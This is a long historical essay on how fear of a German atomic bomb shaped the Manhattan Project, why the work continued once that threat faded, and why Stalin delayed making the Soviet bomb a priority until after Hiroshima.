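Sixteen months later, the MAUD Committee (1941) had slightly more evidence, because it knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to get heavy water. The committee had once thought heavy water important for its own work, but now believed it was useful only for processes "not likely to be of immediate war value". If so, the German purchases suggested that Germany was pursuing the wrong method. The committee took little comfort from this, because the Germans might have realised their mistake by then, and any capable physicist was likely to think of the British method.

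Most of the MAUD report's case for a bomb had nothing to do with Germany. The committee's members wrote that they had started out with more scepticism than belief, but now thought a £5 million plant could make enough material for three bombs a month, with the first ready by the end of 1943. They argued that the effort would not be wasted even if the war ended sooner, since no nation would want to risk "being caught without a weapon of such decisive possibilities", a reason that applies whenever there is more than one great power.

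### Washington makes up its mind

The British had to convince Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the American government's wartime research agency. One of his advisers was Arthur Compton, a Chicago physicist who chaired the National Academy of Sciences' committee on uranium. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* had given first priority to a chain reaction in ordinary uranium, and treated the separation of uranium-235 as something that might become important in time. In London, the MAUD Committee had remarked that most of the American effort was going into energy rather than a bomb.

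Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 without waiting for a new report from Compton's committee, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Gosling recounts that Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible but to come back before starting production. Reed notes that the official historians Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson nevertheless regard this meeting as the fundamental decision to go ahead.

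The Americans were certainly thinking about Germany. Gosling writes that the MAUD report reminded them that fission was a German discovery and that much of a leading Berlin institute had been working on uranium since the spring of 1940. The Nuclear Museum (2014) quotes James Conant, a chemist and Bush's deputy, as saying in September 1941 that if somebody was going to make such a weapon, "we must do it first".

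But when Compton's committee reported in November, it made its case without citing a German bomb project. It mentioned Germany as a target, estimating that one to ten tons of uranium-235 could do as much damage as the 500,000 tons of TNT needed to devastate German military and industrial sites (National Academy of Sciences, 1941). The committee urged haste because within a few years such bombs "may determine military superiority". Bush sent the report to the president ten days before Pearl Harbor.

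### How the Americans estimated the German lead

On 9 March 1942, Bush told Roosevelt that the United States might be in a race, that he had no indication of how far the enemy had got, and that he had taken no definite steps to find out (Bush, 1942, *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt*). Roosevelt replied two days later that time was "very much of the essence" (Roosevelt, 1942, *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*).

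In late June, three leading scientists on the project estimated how quickly Germany could progress toward a bomb. Compton wrote to Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew about plutonium, "and we dare not discount their knowledge", they should be dropping bombs in 1943, a year before the first American bomb was due. Harold Urey, who worked on separating isotopes, thought it "unsafe to assume" that the Germans were less efficient than the Americans. He assumed that they had a year's head start and would need two years to build a separation plant, as the Americans would, and concluded that their plant would be running by the summer of 1943. The physicist Eugene Wigner made a similar calculation from the American plans for producing uranium and plutonium. His memorandum is still secret, but according to Houghton, he expected Germany to have enough material for at least one bomb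 by that summer.

These were in effect estimates of what the Americans themselves would have done with an earlier start. They contained almost no information about Germany apart from the head start. They also left out the most important possibility, that the German government would look at the same physics and decide against a bomb, as it did that same month.

Rumours were then treated as more reliable as they moved up the hierarchy. On 1 June, Szilard passed Compton a false story that Germany had achieved a chain reaction. A son of the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer had told it to an acquaintance of Szilard's. In mid-July, Compton wrote to Conant that he had "apparently reliable information", quite possibly the same story, that the Germans had a chain reaction working. He guessed that it had been running for two or three months and warned that Germany might soon drop bombs filled with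 radioactive material from its reactors. Some scientists in Chicago expected Hitler to attack their city this way on Christmas Day and sent their families to the country.

In December 1942, Bush and the committee of officials and officers overseeing the project asked for money to build full-size plants. Bush's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) estimated that the whole programme would cost about $400 million. The committee thought it "entirely possible" that Germany was six months or a year ahead, but highly improbable that it could use a bomb in 1943. It also wrote that it had almost no real information, so any comparison was "nearly pure speculation". Bush left that phrase out of his covering letter to Roosevelt the next day. He admitted in the letter that nobody knew where the Americans stood, but added that Germany might well produce bombs first.

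Six months later Roosevelt asked Bush again how the Germans were doing. Bush replied that he still didn't know and still worried about being behind.

### Why nobody knew better

Before the war, German nuclear research was easy to follow. In June 1939 the physicist Siegfried Flügge discussed in a German scientific journal whether nuclear energy could be put to use, and that August he published a popular version in a Berlin newspaper. Then the two sides stopped sharing results. Szilard persuaded American scientists to keep their findings secret while the United States was still neutral, according to the Department of Energy, and the German military imposed its own secrecy. After that, the Allies could not tell from Germany's silence whether its physicists were building a bomb or had given up.

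Secrecy also made it harder for the Allies to learn about Germany's progress. In October 1942 the physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf heard that Heisenberg would be lecturing in Zurich, and thought of sending someone to question him. They soon realised that any such conversation would tell him about the Allied project, so they proposed that Weisskopf go to Switzerland and kidnap him instead. The military turned this down, and Weisskopf later called the plan "harebrained". Professional spies rarely knew enough physics to recognise an important clue, and every officer who learned what to look for was one more person who could give the secret away.

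Most of the information that did get out was hearsay. Debye, the former director of the Berlin institute, reported in 1940 that practically everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics went in and out of the building. An American colonel had heard a German officer say that all the physicists were busy with atomic research. Preston quotes a newspaper report from May 1940 that every German scientist in the field had orders to drop all other work. Each story was a plausible exaggeration of the small Uranium Project, and the stories seemed to confirm one another.

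Heavy water was the best physical clue, and the Allies interpreted it in two ways. In July 1941 the MAUD Committee thought it suggested reactors for producing power, which could wait until after the war. By December 1942 Bush's committee knew that a reactor also makes plutonium, and it listed the heavy water shipments from Norway as a sign that Germany might be following one of the paths to a bomb. The shipments were consistent with both interpretations, and also with a research group that wanted to see a chain reaction for its own sake, which is close to what Germany had.

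Bush tried one more systematic approach in the summer of 1942. A bomb plant would need a great deal of electricity, so he searched economic data for German power stations that had grown suspiciously large. None of the known extensions was big enough to supply such a plant. He concluded that a secret plant could draw its power from the existing grid, so the search was inconclusive. His reasoning was sound, but it left him no practical way to find evidence against a German bomb from across the Atlantic.

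Lacking information about the German project, Allied scientists judged it by the reputations of the people likely to be working on it. Many of the Manhattan Project's leading scientists had trained in Germany and knew the scientists who had stayed there. Goudsmit, of the Alsos Mission, wrote that every physicist in the world knew that only Heisenberg could be "the brains" of a German uranium project. When Heisenberg toured the United States in the summer of 1939, friends at several universities begged him to stay. He refused, and most of them decided that he was a patriot who would serve his country in the coming war. Hahn had already served Germany by working on poison gas in the First World War.

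This was decent evidence about talent and loyalty, but it gave the Allies no information about budgets and very little about whether a great theorist could run an engineering project. Frisch and Peierls had made a similar inference when they guessed that the chemist Klaus Clusius would run the German plant, because he had invented the best method of separating isotopes. His method was the hot and cold tube that Harteck tried without success.

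### Groves's rule

Groves took over atomic intelligence in 1943. He wrote in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, that until the Americans had positive knowledge to the contrary, they had to assume that Germany's best scientists and engineers were working on a bomb with the full support of their government and industry. He thought it would have been dangerous to assume anything less. Urey and Compton had reasoned the same way before Groves was in charge. Popp and colleagues point out that Groves also thought Germany might speed up its work by using forced labour and ignoring safety.

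The rule assigns the burden of proof based on the consequences of being wrong. The Allies would waste money if they overestimated Germany, but if they underestimated it, Hitler might have the only atomic bombs in the world.

A small calculation shows how far this argument can go. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that a bomb project costs 2 units, and that a German atomic monopoly would cost the Allies 200. Suppose also that an Allied bomb would prevent half of that loss, perhaps by deterring Germany. If $p$ is the probability that Germany gets a bomb, the project's expected benefit is

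$$p \times 0.5 \times 200 = 100p$$

and it is worth its cost whenever $100p$ is greater than 2, which means whenever $p$ is above 2 per cent.

| Chance of a German bomb (invented) | Expected loss avoided | Net benefit after a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 48 |
| 20% | 20 | 18 |
| 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 2% | 2 | 0 |
| 1% | 1 | −1 |

With these numbers, somebody who saw only a 5 per cent chance of a German bomb should still have built an Allied one. Groves didn't need to believe that Germany was ahead, or even that it was probably trying. But the benefit shrinks in proportion to $p$, and below 2 per cent the fear of a German bomb would not have justified the project.

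That threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If Compton was right that German bombs would arrive a year before American ones, the American bomb might come too late to prevent much of the loss. If it prevented only 5 per cent of the loss instead of half, the project would break even at a probability of 20 per cent, and bombing the German plants would look like a better use of the money. Compton did ask for secret agents to "locate and disrupt" the German work. The project might also have costs beyond its budget. If building a bomb was likely to start an arms race with some other country, at an expected cost of 10, the threshold would rise from 2 to 12 per cent. The 1942 estimates show no sign of such an allowance.

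The rule's weakness is that it treats a 5 per cent chance and a 95 per cent chance alike. That did little harm while both were far above the threshold. It does more harm as the probability falls, because somebody who always assumes the worst has no reason to notice the change. If the imagined disaster is large enough, almost any probability will justify almost any project, so the argument only limits people who say in advance what would change their minds. Groves did say, in effect, that positive knowledge would change his. Getting that knowledge meant sending people into Europe behind the armies, which took until late 1944.

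### Did the fear drive the project?

Nobody decided in 1941 to spend the nearly $2 billion that the bomb programme had cost by the end of 1945. The MAUD Committee's plant would have cost about $20 million at the exchange rate of the time, and the National Academy's estimate that November was $80 million to $130 million for the whole programme. By December 1942 the estimate had risen to $400 million.

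Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the project by August 1945, far more than its peak workforce of 125,000. His estimate is slightly below the National Academies' range. Popp and colleagues report that DuPont, the company that built Hanford, hired over 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500 at work on the remote site. At Oak Ridge, engineers borrowed more than 12,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets of the electromagnetic plant.

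Walker finds such an effort hard to imagine without the German project, and the people involved mostly agreed with him. Goudsmit recalled that "the thought of German superiority drove them almost to panic". He published that in 1947, when scientists who had helped to destroy two Japanese cities had good reason to remember the German threat vividly. In *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen*, Wellerstein (2016) complains that people still use the story of a narrowly won race to avoid moral questions about what the Americans did. But the fear is also evident in the letters of June 1942 and in Bethe and Weisskopf's kidnapping plan, which were all written before the bombings.

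The chronology gives less support to the idea that fear of Germany drove the project. Szilard and his friends feared a German bomb in 1939, but the government did very little about it for two years. Roosevelt approved the start of production on 17 June 1942. Wigner, Compton and Urey made their alarming estimates of when Germany might have a bomb between 20 and 26 June, too late to have caused that decision. Houghton attributes the decision to an acute fear of German research. He may well be right about the mood, since Bush's letter in March shows that the general worry was older than the estimates.

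Houghton also describes how American progress in turn increased the fear of Germany. In the first half of 1942 the Americans learned that uranium-235 would split more readily than they had thought, that a bomb would be more powerful, and that they could probably separate enough material. Their fear grew with each success because they assumed the Germans could do the same, not because of anything that happened in Germany.

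Between 1939 and 1942, a bomb came to look feasible and the United States entered the war. Hewlett and Anderson blame the slow start on American neutrality and on physicists who did not like to think about weapons. The British gave Bush a design, a cost estimate and a date, and Pearl Harbor ended American neutrality. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account published days after Nagasaki, explains the expansion by the chance of getting bombs in time to use them in the war.

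However, British persuasion was itself partly a result of the fear of Germany. Frisch and Peierls, both refugees from the Nazis, had wanted a British bomb to counter a German one. The MAUD report reached Washington as a sober engineering proposal, but fear of Germany had motivated much of the British work behind it.

Bush's committee had other motives. It thought that one very powerful bomb, with others to follow, "might readily end the war" if the enemy was already wavering. Reactors would produce both power and bomb material, and the committee wrote that if other nations were going to have them, the United States must have them too. It thought this might justify continuing work on reactors even if the war was likely to end before a bomb was ready.

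Wellerstein suggests asking why the United States gambled on building a bomb, rather than the usual question of why Germany failed to build one. Several countries had research programmes during the war, but only the United States went on to production. In 1941, deciding that a bomb could be ready in time meant making a risky guess about the future. On his account, Germany's conclusion that a bomb was not worth the expense was the ordinary one.

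Fear of a German bomb can only partly explain the Manhattan Project. Britain was at least as frightened and far closer to Germany, but could not afford the plants needed to make a bomb. The United States had the money and the industry, and its factories were out of reach of enemy bombers. Those advantages made the gamble possible, but they don't explain why the United States wanted to take it. The hope of a decisive weapon doesn't fully explain that either, since Germany's leaders could have had the same hope and still chose not to pursue the bomb.

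If Bush had learned in early 1942 that Germany was not trying to build a bomb, a programme of some kind would probably still have gone ahead. The National Academy's argument about military superiority would still have held, and so would the MAUD Committee's warning about being caught without the weapon. But neither argument required a bomb by 1945. The government could have tested one method at a time, instead of paying for three at once because it did not seem safe to drop any of them. Uranium and plutonium plants would have had to compete for steel and engineers with ships and aircraft already known to work. Bush's committee warned that without the very highest priority, the delays might leave no reason to continue "on any basis of war-time use".

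The best rival explanation for the hurry is the wish to end the war sooner, and we can't tell from the documents how much that wish mattered compared with the fear of Germany. But fear didn't have to be the main reason for the hurry to change what happened in August 1945. Wellerstein points out that if the schedule had slipped by a few months, no atomic bomb would have been ready before the war ended. Fear of Germany very probably sped the project up by at least that much, so without it the United States would probably have finished the bomb in peacetime, perhaps in secret, rather than in time to use it on Hiroshima.

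## Why did the project continue once the German threat had gone?

Good news about Germany arrived in stages between 1942 and the spring of 1945, but the Manhattan Project did not slow down at any of them. Such news might have slowed the project if fear of Germany was speeding it up.

### What the British knew

Britain had far better spies in Europe than the United States did, including Paul Rosbaud, the science editor who questioned Gerlach in 1945. Wellerstein (2015) writes in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* that by the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. The British could follow Heisenberg's movements all too easily and saw no sign of industrial-scale work.

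Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) dates the discovery more than a year earlier. It says that by the summer of 1942 a senior Norwegian at the heavy-water plant had told the British that the shipments were going to only two addresses, the physics institute in Berlin and a quinine factory in Leipzig. The article takes this as confirmation that the German work was still experimental, and presents it as unfortunate that Britain did not tell Washington before the Manhattan Project began.

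The two addresses were weaker evidence than that. A German government that badly wanted a bomb would still have sent its first heavy water to physicists. American bomb research was also spread across university laboratories in the summer of 1942, even though it was about to become an enormous industrial programme. Roosevelt had approved production only on 17 June.

The British may have kept some intelligence to themselves in 1942, but they did share their conclusion in late 1943 that a German atomic weapon was unlikely. Groves had just set up his own intelligence group and was working more closely with them. In January 1944 he wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington, that he agreed, but he did not consider the question closed. There were continuing reports that Germany had enough raw material, and its scientists had taken an early interest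 in fission. Groves wrote that both points "must be explained away" before the Allies could safely ignore the danger. The British had failed to find a German bomb project, but one could still have existed.

Officials in Washington had the British assessment and partly believed it. The change shows in what Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told the few members of Congress who knew about the bomb. In February 1944 he said that "we are probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that there had been a serious race "in the early part of this effort". Bush, who was at the June meeting, thought the Americans were probably well ahead after the heavy bombing of German industry. Wellerstein points out that by then Stimson was using the German threat to justify what the project had already done.

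### The Alsos Mission

General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, suggested a separate intelligence unit under the Manhattan Project in the autumn of 1943 because Groves would not share the secret with ordinary intelligence officers. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014), Groves was horrified to learn that army intelligence had named the unit Alsos, after the Greek word for "groves". He kept the name because changing it would have drawn attention.

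Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash commanded the mission, and Goudsmit became its chief scientist. According to the New York Review of Books, Goudsmit suited the job because he was born in the Netherlands, spoke several European languages and knew many of the German physicists personally. He also had no first-hand knowledge of the American project, so he could question prisoners without revealing its secrets.

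The first witnesses agreed with the British. In Italy, the physicists Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick said they had done no atomic research for Germany, and guessed that a German bomb would take at least ten years. In Paris, which the mission entered with the first Allied troops in August 1944, Frédéric Joliot-Curie said the Germans had made little progress. He could judge because several German scientists had visited or worked in his laboratory, but many of the Americans didn't entirely trust him. But none of these men had worked inside the German project.

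The Alsos team found better evidence in Strasbourg, on the French side of the German border. The Germans had put several leading scientists on the university's staff and ordered new equipment for nuclear research. The team arrived in November 1944, as soon as American troops entered the city. According to HistoryNet, the captured scientists refused to talk, but Goudsmit found a large collection of their papers.

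By the end of the month he had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time". He relied on the documents, laboratory inspections, interviews, and tests of river water for radioactivity. A production reactor cooled by a river, like those at Hanford, would have left radioactive traces downstream.

Historians differ on how much this settled. Houghton credits Groves's intelligence organisation with convincing American leaders that there would be no German bomb. Wellerstein thinks Groves was not fully convinced until the spring of 1945, and that even Goudsmit wanted confirmation. Both could be right if most officials now thought a German bomb very unlikely while Groves, who assumed the worst until he had proof, still wanted to rule it out. Wellerstein also suspects the uncertainty was convenient for Groves, since such a terrible threat could justify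 almost anything.

The search therefore went on. Big Think reports that further study of the Strasbourg material confirmed that Heisenberg had moved his laboratory from Berlin to Hechingen, about seventy miles from Strasbourg, as the British physicist R. V. Jones had already told Goudsmit. By the time the mission entered Germany on 24 February 1945, it also had the job of keeping German scientists and uranium away from the Soviet Union.

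A uranium works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, lay in the planned Soviet zone, and American troops could not reach it before Soviet troops did. At Groves's request, 612 bombers destroyed it on 15 March. Hechingen lay in the zone promised to France, so an American force crossed ahead of the advancing French army and took the town on 24 April. There Pash's men detained Hahn and Weizsäcker, who told them that the project's records were in a sealed drum in the cesspool behind his house. Pash's men caught Heisenberg in Bavaria in early May.

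Groves was satisfied when his officers found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, in central Germany. It was most of the ore the German army had taken from Belgium in 1940, and the raw material he had worried about in his letter to Dill fifteen months earlier. He wrote to Marshall that its capture "would seem to remove definitely any possibility" of a German atomic bomb in that war. Groves had said what evidence would change his mind, and when he got it, he changed his mind about the German threat.

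Los Alamos had hardly any bomb material when Goudsmit reached his conclusion in November. The Americans therefore produced nearly all of the material for the 1945 bombs after they had good evidence that Germany was not making any.

### From Germany to Japan

The likely target had changed well before the Strasbourg papers were found. IEER's *Always the Target* cites fragmentary evidence that in May 1943 senior planners already assumed they would use the first bombs on Japanese forces. Most scientists did not know this. One recalled that they "never worried that the Japanese would have the bomb" and thought only about Germany.

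American intelligence didn't worry about a Japanese bomb either. According to Houghton, officials thought Japan lacked the uranium, the industry and enough qualified physicists, and they saw no sign that it was trying. An American bomb could be held in reserve to deter Hitler in case he had one, but against Japan it could only be used to strike first. Bush tried to make a similar point to Roosevelt in June 1943, saying that the programme's emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind. He noted afterwards that he didn't think he had got the idea across.

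*FDR and the bomb* (Wellerstein, 2016) collects most of the few traces Roosevelt left of what he thought about the bomb. On 18 September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that a bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Four days later Roosevelt asked Bush whether the United States should use it on Japan, or only test it at home and threaten to use it. Bush replied that the question needed careful discussion but could wait for quite some time. Roosevelt agreed, and neither he nor Truman held that discussion.

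Late that December, with German armies counter-attacking in the west, Roosevelt asked Groves whether a bomb might soon be ready for use against Germany. Groves told him it would not be ready until the summer. Groves recalled this conversation much later, so the details may be off. If his account is roughly right, the president was still interested in dropping an American bomb on Germany a month after Goudsmit had reported that there was no German one to deter.

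The project continued partly because winning the war had been one of its purposes from early on. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, quotes Bush telling Roosevelt in July 1941 that the use of such a weapon "might be determining". In October 1942 Stimson instructed Groves to produce the bomb as early as possible "so as to bring the war to a conclusion", and to save even a single day if he could. The discovery that Germany had no bomb removed one reason for the project, but Groves's orders did not depend on German progress and so did not change.

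### Rotblat leaves

Many of the scientists, by contrast, had joined because of the German threat. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, resigned when that threat disappeared. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* calls him the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons.

In an interview quoted in the book *Joseph Rotblat*, Rotblat said he had doubted from the beginning that his presence was justified, but had stayed because the Germans might find a shortcut. In March 1944, Groves came to dinner at the house where Rotblat was living with James Chadwick, the head of the British team. In *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat remembered Groves saying that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he could not vouch for the exact words. He was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying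 every day fighting Germany. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who used to come to Rotblat's room to hear the BBC news, talked to him about the danger of a nuclear arms race between East and West.

Rotblat also concluded from the slow progress at Los Alamos that if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were not going to build one first. Like Compton and Urey in 1942, he was judging Germany by the American project, but he reached the opposite conclusion. When he learned towards the end of 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave.

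The security service nearly stopped Rotblat from leaving. It had a thick file accusing him of planning to return to England and parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the conversations it reported were invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

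Rotblat published this account in 1985, after decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons, and Wellerstein notes that other factors may have contributed to his departure. Even so, because of the order to keep silent, any colleague with similar doubts would have heard that Rotblat was going home for family reasons.

Rotblat pieced together others' reasons for staying from conversations he had before he resigned and long afterwards. The most common reason was curiosity. People wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some were willing to wait until the war was over, because they believed the bomb would save American lives in the fight with Japan. A few agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to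 let others decide.

The first two reasons both left scientists little or no time to argue before the bomb was used. A scientist who put off the argument until after the test had three weeks before Hiroshima, while waiting for peace meant waiting until after the bombing. Some scientists did try to influence the government in the summer of 1945, but work on the bomb continued as they did.

### Why the government kept going

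Curiosity can explain why the physicists kept working, but the simplest explanation for why the US government kept paying for the plants is the war with Japan. In June 1945 Truman and his military chiefs approved an invasion for about 1 November, with possibly 30,000 casualties in the first thirty days. Bernstein argues that policymakers could not have justified, to themselves or to the public, losing American lives while holding back a weapon that might end the war. Stopping work on a weapon that was nearly ready would have been just as hard to justify.

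The money already spent also mattered, in two ways. It made finishing cheap. In the invented example of Groves's rule, a project with an expected benefit of $100p$ and a cost of 2 units was worth starting only if $p$, the chance of a German bomb, was above 2 per cent. Once the government has spent 1.5 of the 2 units, only the last 0.5 is still at stake, and the threshold drops to half of one per cent. If the bomb would also be worth $J$ units in the war with Japan, finishing makes sense whenever

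$$100p + J > 0.5$$

Any value of $J$ above 0.5 satisfies this even when $p$ is zero. It could therefore be rational to finish a project without a German threat, even if the project needed one to get started.

The second effect was political. If the project had ended with no bomb, somebody would have had to account for nearly $2 billion. Stimson had told only a handful of congressmen what the money was for, and some insiders thought it was being wasted. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, kept predicting that the bomb would fail. James Byrnes, the former head of war mobilisation whom Truman was about to make secretary of state, had recently suspected that the project was an expensive folly. The need to justify the spending is a plausible motive for continuing, but there is little evidence for it. Bernstein does describe the $2 billion as a political constraint on Truman,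 but he is arguing that Truman could hardly have shared so costly a weapon with the Soviet Union.

The evidence for momentum is better, because the records show that officials repeatedly did not ask whether to use the bomb. Truman, who became president on 12 April 1945, had barely heard of the Manhattan Project. He inherited Roosevelt's advisers and their assumption that the bomb was a legitimate weapon. When Stimson briefed him on 25 April, they discussed what the bomb would mean for relations with Moscow and took its use on Japan for granted. Truman then set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic policy. Its members discussed how to use the bomb, as Stimson had not asked them whether to use it.

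Secrecy helped prevent debate about whether to continue. Few people knew both how weak the German effort was and how far the American one had got, and most of those who did were running the project. An outsider with the right information might not have changed much. Bohr met Heisenberg in occupied Copenhagen in 1941, and people still argue about what they said. Wellerstein thinks it hardly matters. Even if Heisenberg had said outright that Germany was not building a bomb, the Allied project had too much momentum by the time Bohr reached the Allies in 1943, and few people would have believed Bohr without proof.

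### Was the bomb really about Moscow?

Groves's remark at dinner raises the possibility that the Soviet Union had quietly replaced Germany as the reason for the bomb. The best-known case for a Soviet motive is the historian Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), though it concerns the use of the bomb rather than its completion. In Bernstein's account of the argument, Truman's government had ulterior motives for rejecting other ways of ending the war. Stimson supposedly proposed in April 1945 that Truman put off a confrontation with Stalin until the bomb was ready. In July, Truman did not invite Stalin to sign the proclamation calling on Japan to surrender. On Alperovitz's reading, Truman feared that a Soviet signature might lead Japan to surrender before the Americans could drop the bomb.

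Much of the evidence for a Soviet motive is undisputed. Roosevelt never told the Soviet Union about the project, even after Stimson told him in September 1943 that Soviet spies were getting information about it. On the last day of 1944 Stimson advised him not to confide in Moscow without "a real quid pro quo". Truman delayed the Potsdam conference with Stalin and Churchill until he could know whether the bomb worked. Stimson called the bomb the "master card". On 6 June 1945 he and Truman discussed what the Soviet Union might concede in return for a share in atomic energy, and Truman mentioned Poland, Romania, Yugoslavia and Manchuria.

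Bernstein accepts nearly all of this but still concludes that the main purpose was to end the war quickly and that impressing Moscow was secondary. The assumption that the United States would use the bomb in combat dated from when the project was aimed mainly at Germany, so the quarrels of 1945 can't have produced it. He finds no record of Stimson proposing a delayed showdown in April. In May, Stimson advised waiting for the test before deciding how much to concede. As for the proclamation, Bernstein thinks it more likely that Truman did not want to ask Stalin for a favour.

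There is some evidence that Washington wanted to end the war with Japan before the Soviet Union joined it, as Stalin had promised to do. On 28 July Byrnes said he was "most anxious" to finish the war before the Russians came in, and Bernstein agrees that Truman was probably trying to delay or prevent Soviet entry. Byrnes's remark supports the view that American leaders had the Soviet Union in mind. But it counts against the most conspiratorial version of the argument, that they prolonged the war so they could drop a bomb, because a government in a hurry for Japan to surrender had no reason to do that.

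In Bernstein's account, the Soviet motive mainly discouraged officials from reconsidering the use of the bomb. He suggests that they would probably have looked harder at the alternatives if they had expected its use to harm American aims after the war, but they expected it to help.

His ranking fits the records on the bombing of Japan better than Alperovitz's does. The decision to finish the bomb is a slightly different matter, because a country can get diplomatic leverage from a weapon without dropping it. Szilard gave two versions of a conversation he had with Byrnes in May 1945. In 1949 he recalled Byrnes saying that "possessing and demonstrating the bomb" would make Russia more manageable. In 1960 he mentioned only possessing it. Byrnes reportedly denied Szilard's account of the conversation. If the later version is closer to the truth, Byrnes had given a reason to complete the bomb that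 would still have applied if Japan had surrendered that spring, but that did not require an attack on a city.

### How much did the project still need Germany?

By September 1944 at the latest, the people in charge no longer needed the German threat as a reason to build the bomb. That month, before Goudsmit had seen the Strasbourg papers, Roosevelt and Churchill wrote of using it on Japan. For scientists like Rotblat, Germany remained the reason for the work until the end of that year, but their consent turned out not to matter much, since Rotblat's resignation did not delay the project.

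Neither Japan nor the Soviet Union replaced Germany as a rival in a race for the bomb. Japan was a target, but the Americans were not worried about a Japanese bomb. The Soviet Union was a likely future rival, but the officials planning for the summer of 1945 were not hurrying to finish before it built a bomb. From late 1944 they hurried mostly because of the war itself, and partly because Byrnes wanted to end it before Soviet troops moved. The report that Groves gave Roosevelt at the end of December 1944 predicted that a weapon would be ready for use in early August 1945, and the project kept to that schedule after Germany surrendered in May.

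## Why did Stalin wait until after Hiroshima to make the bomb a priority?

By the summer of 1945, the Soviet government knew far more about the Manhattan Project than Washington had known about the German bomb project. In June, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Agents told Beria that the Americans would test it on 10 July, six days before the actual test. Yet the Soviet project was still tiny. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), Holloway estimates that it had roughly a thousand people, or fewer, in early 1945. That May, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more staff for Kurchatov's laboratory.

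### A laboratory without uranium

Soviet physicists worked out without help from spies that a bomb might be possible. In 1941 the Leningrad physicists Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that an explosive chain reaction would take about 10 kilograms of uranium. They started from Peierls's published paper on critical mass, which he and Frisch also used for their secret memorandum. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped the work before Khariton and Zeldovich could publish.

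The MAUD report reached Moscow that October. The source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the British spies known as the Cambridge Five, according to a New York Review of Books review of Holloway's book on Stalin and the bomb. Soviet leaders did nothing with the report. German armies were closing in on Moscow, and a weapon that would take two or three years to build could not help stop them.

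In April 1942 Georgii Flerov, the physicist who had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, wrote to Stalin urging him to restart nuclear research. His letter may not have been enough. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that Stalin also received information about German work on a bomb, by a different route from the British reports. Abram Ioffe, the head of the Leningrad institute where many of the country's nuclear physicists had trained, then drafted the order that Stalin signed on 28 September. If Holloway is right, the German Uranium Project helped start Soviet research as well as American.

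The Kurchatov Institute, which grew out of Laboratory No. 2, describes Stalin's order in grander terms. In *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, the institute's own historians Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025) call it a strategic decision without which the country would have faced the atomic threat unprepared. But the order only asked whether a bomb was possible. They also give some credit to a memorandum in which Beria told Stalin about foreign bomb research. By their own references, Beria sent it on 6 October, eight days after Stalin signed the order.

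Finding someone to lead the work was hard. Molotov, the foreign minister, who oversaw it at first, recalled asking Pyotr Kapitsa, a well-known physicist who had worked for years in Cambridge. Kapitsa answered that the atomic bomb was not a weapon of this war but a matter for the future. Kurchatov, who had been protecting warships from magnetic mines, had similar doubts and took the job reluctantly. He changed his view of the physics when he read the stolen MAUD report that autumn, and told his superiors that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought. On 27 November 1942 he proposed that Molotov chair a special committee that included scientists to manage the work. Stalin did not set up such a committee until almost three years later, two weeks after Hiroshima.

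Kurchatov started with a gram of radium, 20 kilograms of uranium, two lathes and 30,000 roubles. By January 1944 Laboratory No. 2 had 100 people, including support staff. In the summer of 1943 he had asked for the country to accumulate 100 tonnes of uranium over 1944 and 1945, but the government planned to make 500 kilograms of the metal in 1944. At that rate, Soviet industry would have needed a century to make the roughly 50 tonnes used in the first Soviet reactor.

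Meanwhile, the intelligence kept getting better. In September 1944 Kurchatov spent a month on a new delivery of about 3,000 pages. On the 29th he wrote to Beria that other countries had gathered more scientific and engineering power around uranium than the world had ever seen, but that the situation at home was "completely unsatisfactory" (Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*). In the fuller text that Kovalchuk and colleagues print, he complained that he was short of raw materials, that isotope separation was going badly, and that the other organisations involved had no common leadership and underestimated the problem.

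That same day, 29 September, Beria ordered his spies to find out more about uranium work abroad, though Kurchatov hardly lacked information. Merkulov (1944) mentions the order in *Letter from Boris Merkulov (USSR People's Commissar for State Security)*. Historians dispute the letter's claim that Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had been an early informant. The matching dates also don't prove that Kurchatov's complaint prompted Beria's order.

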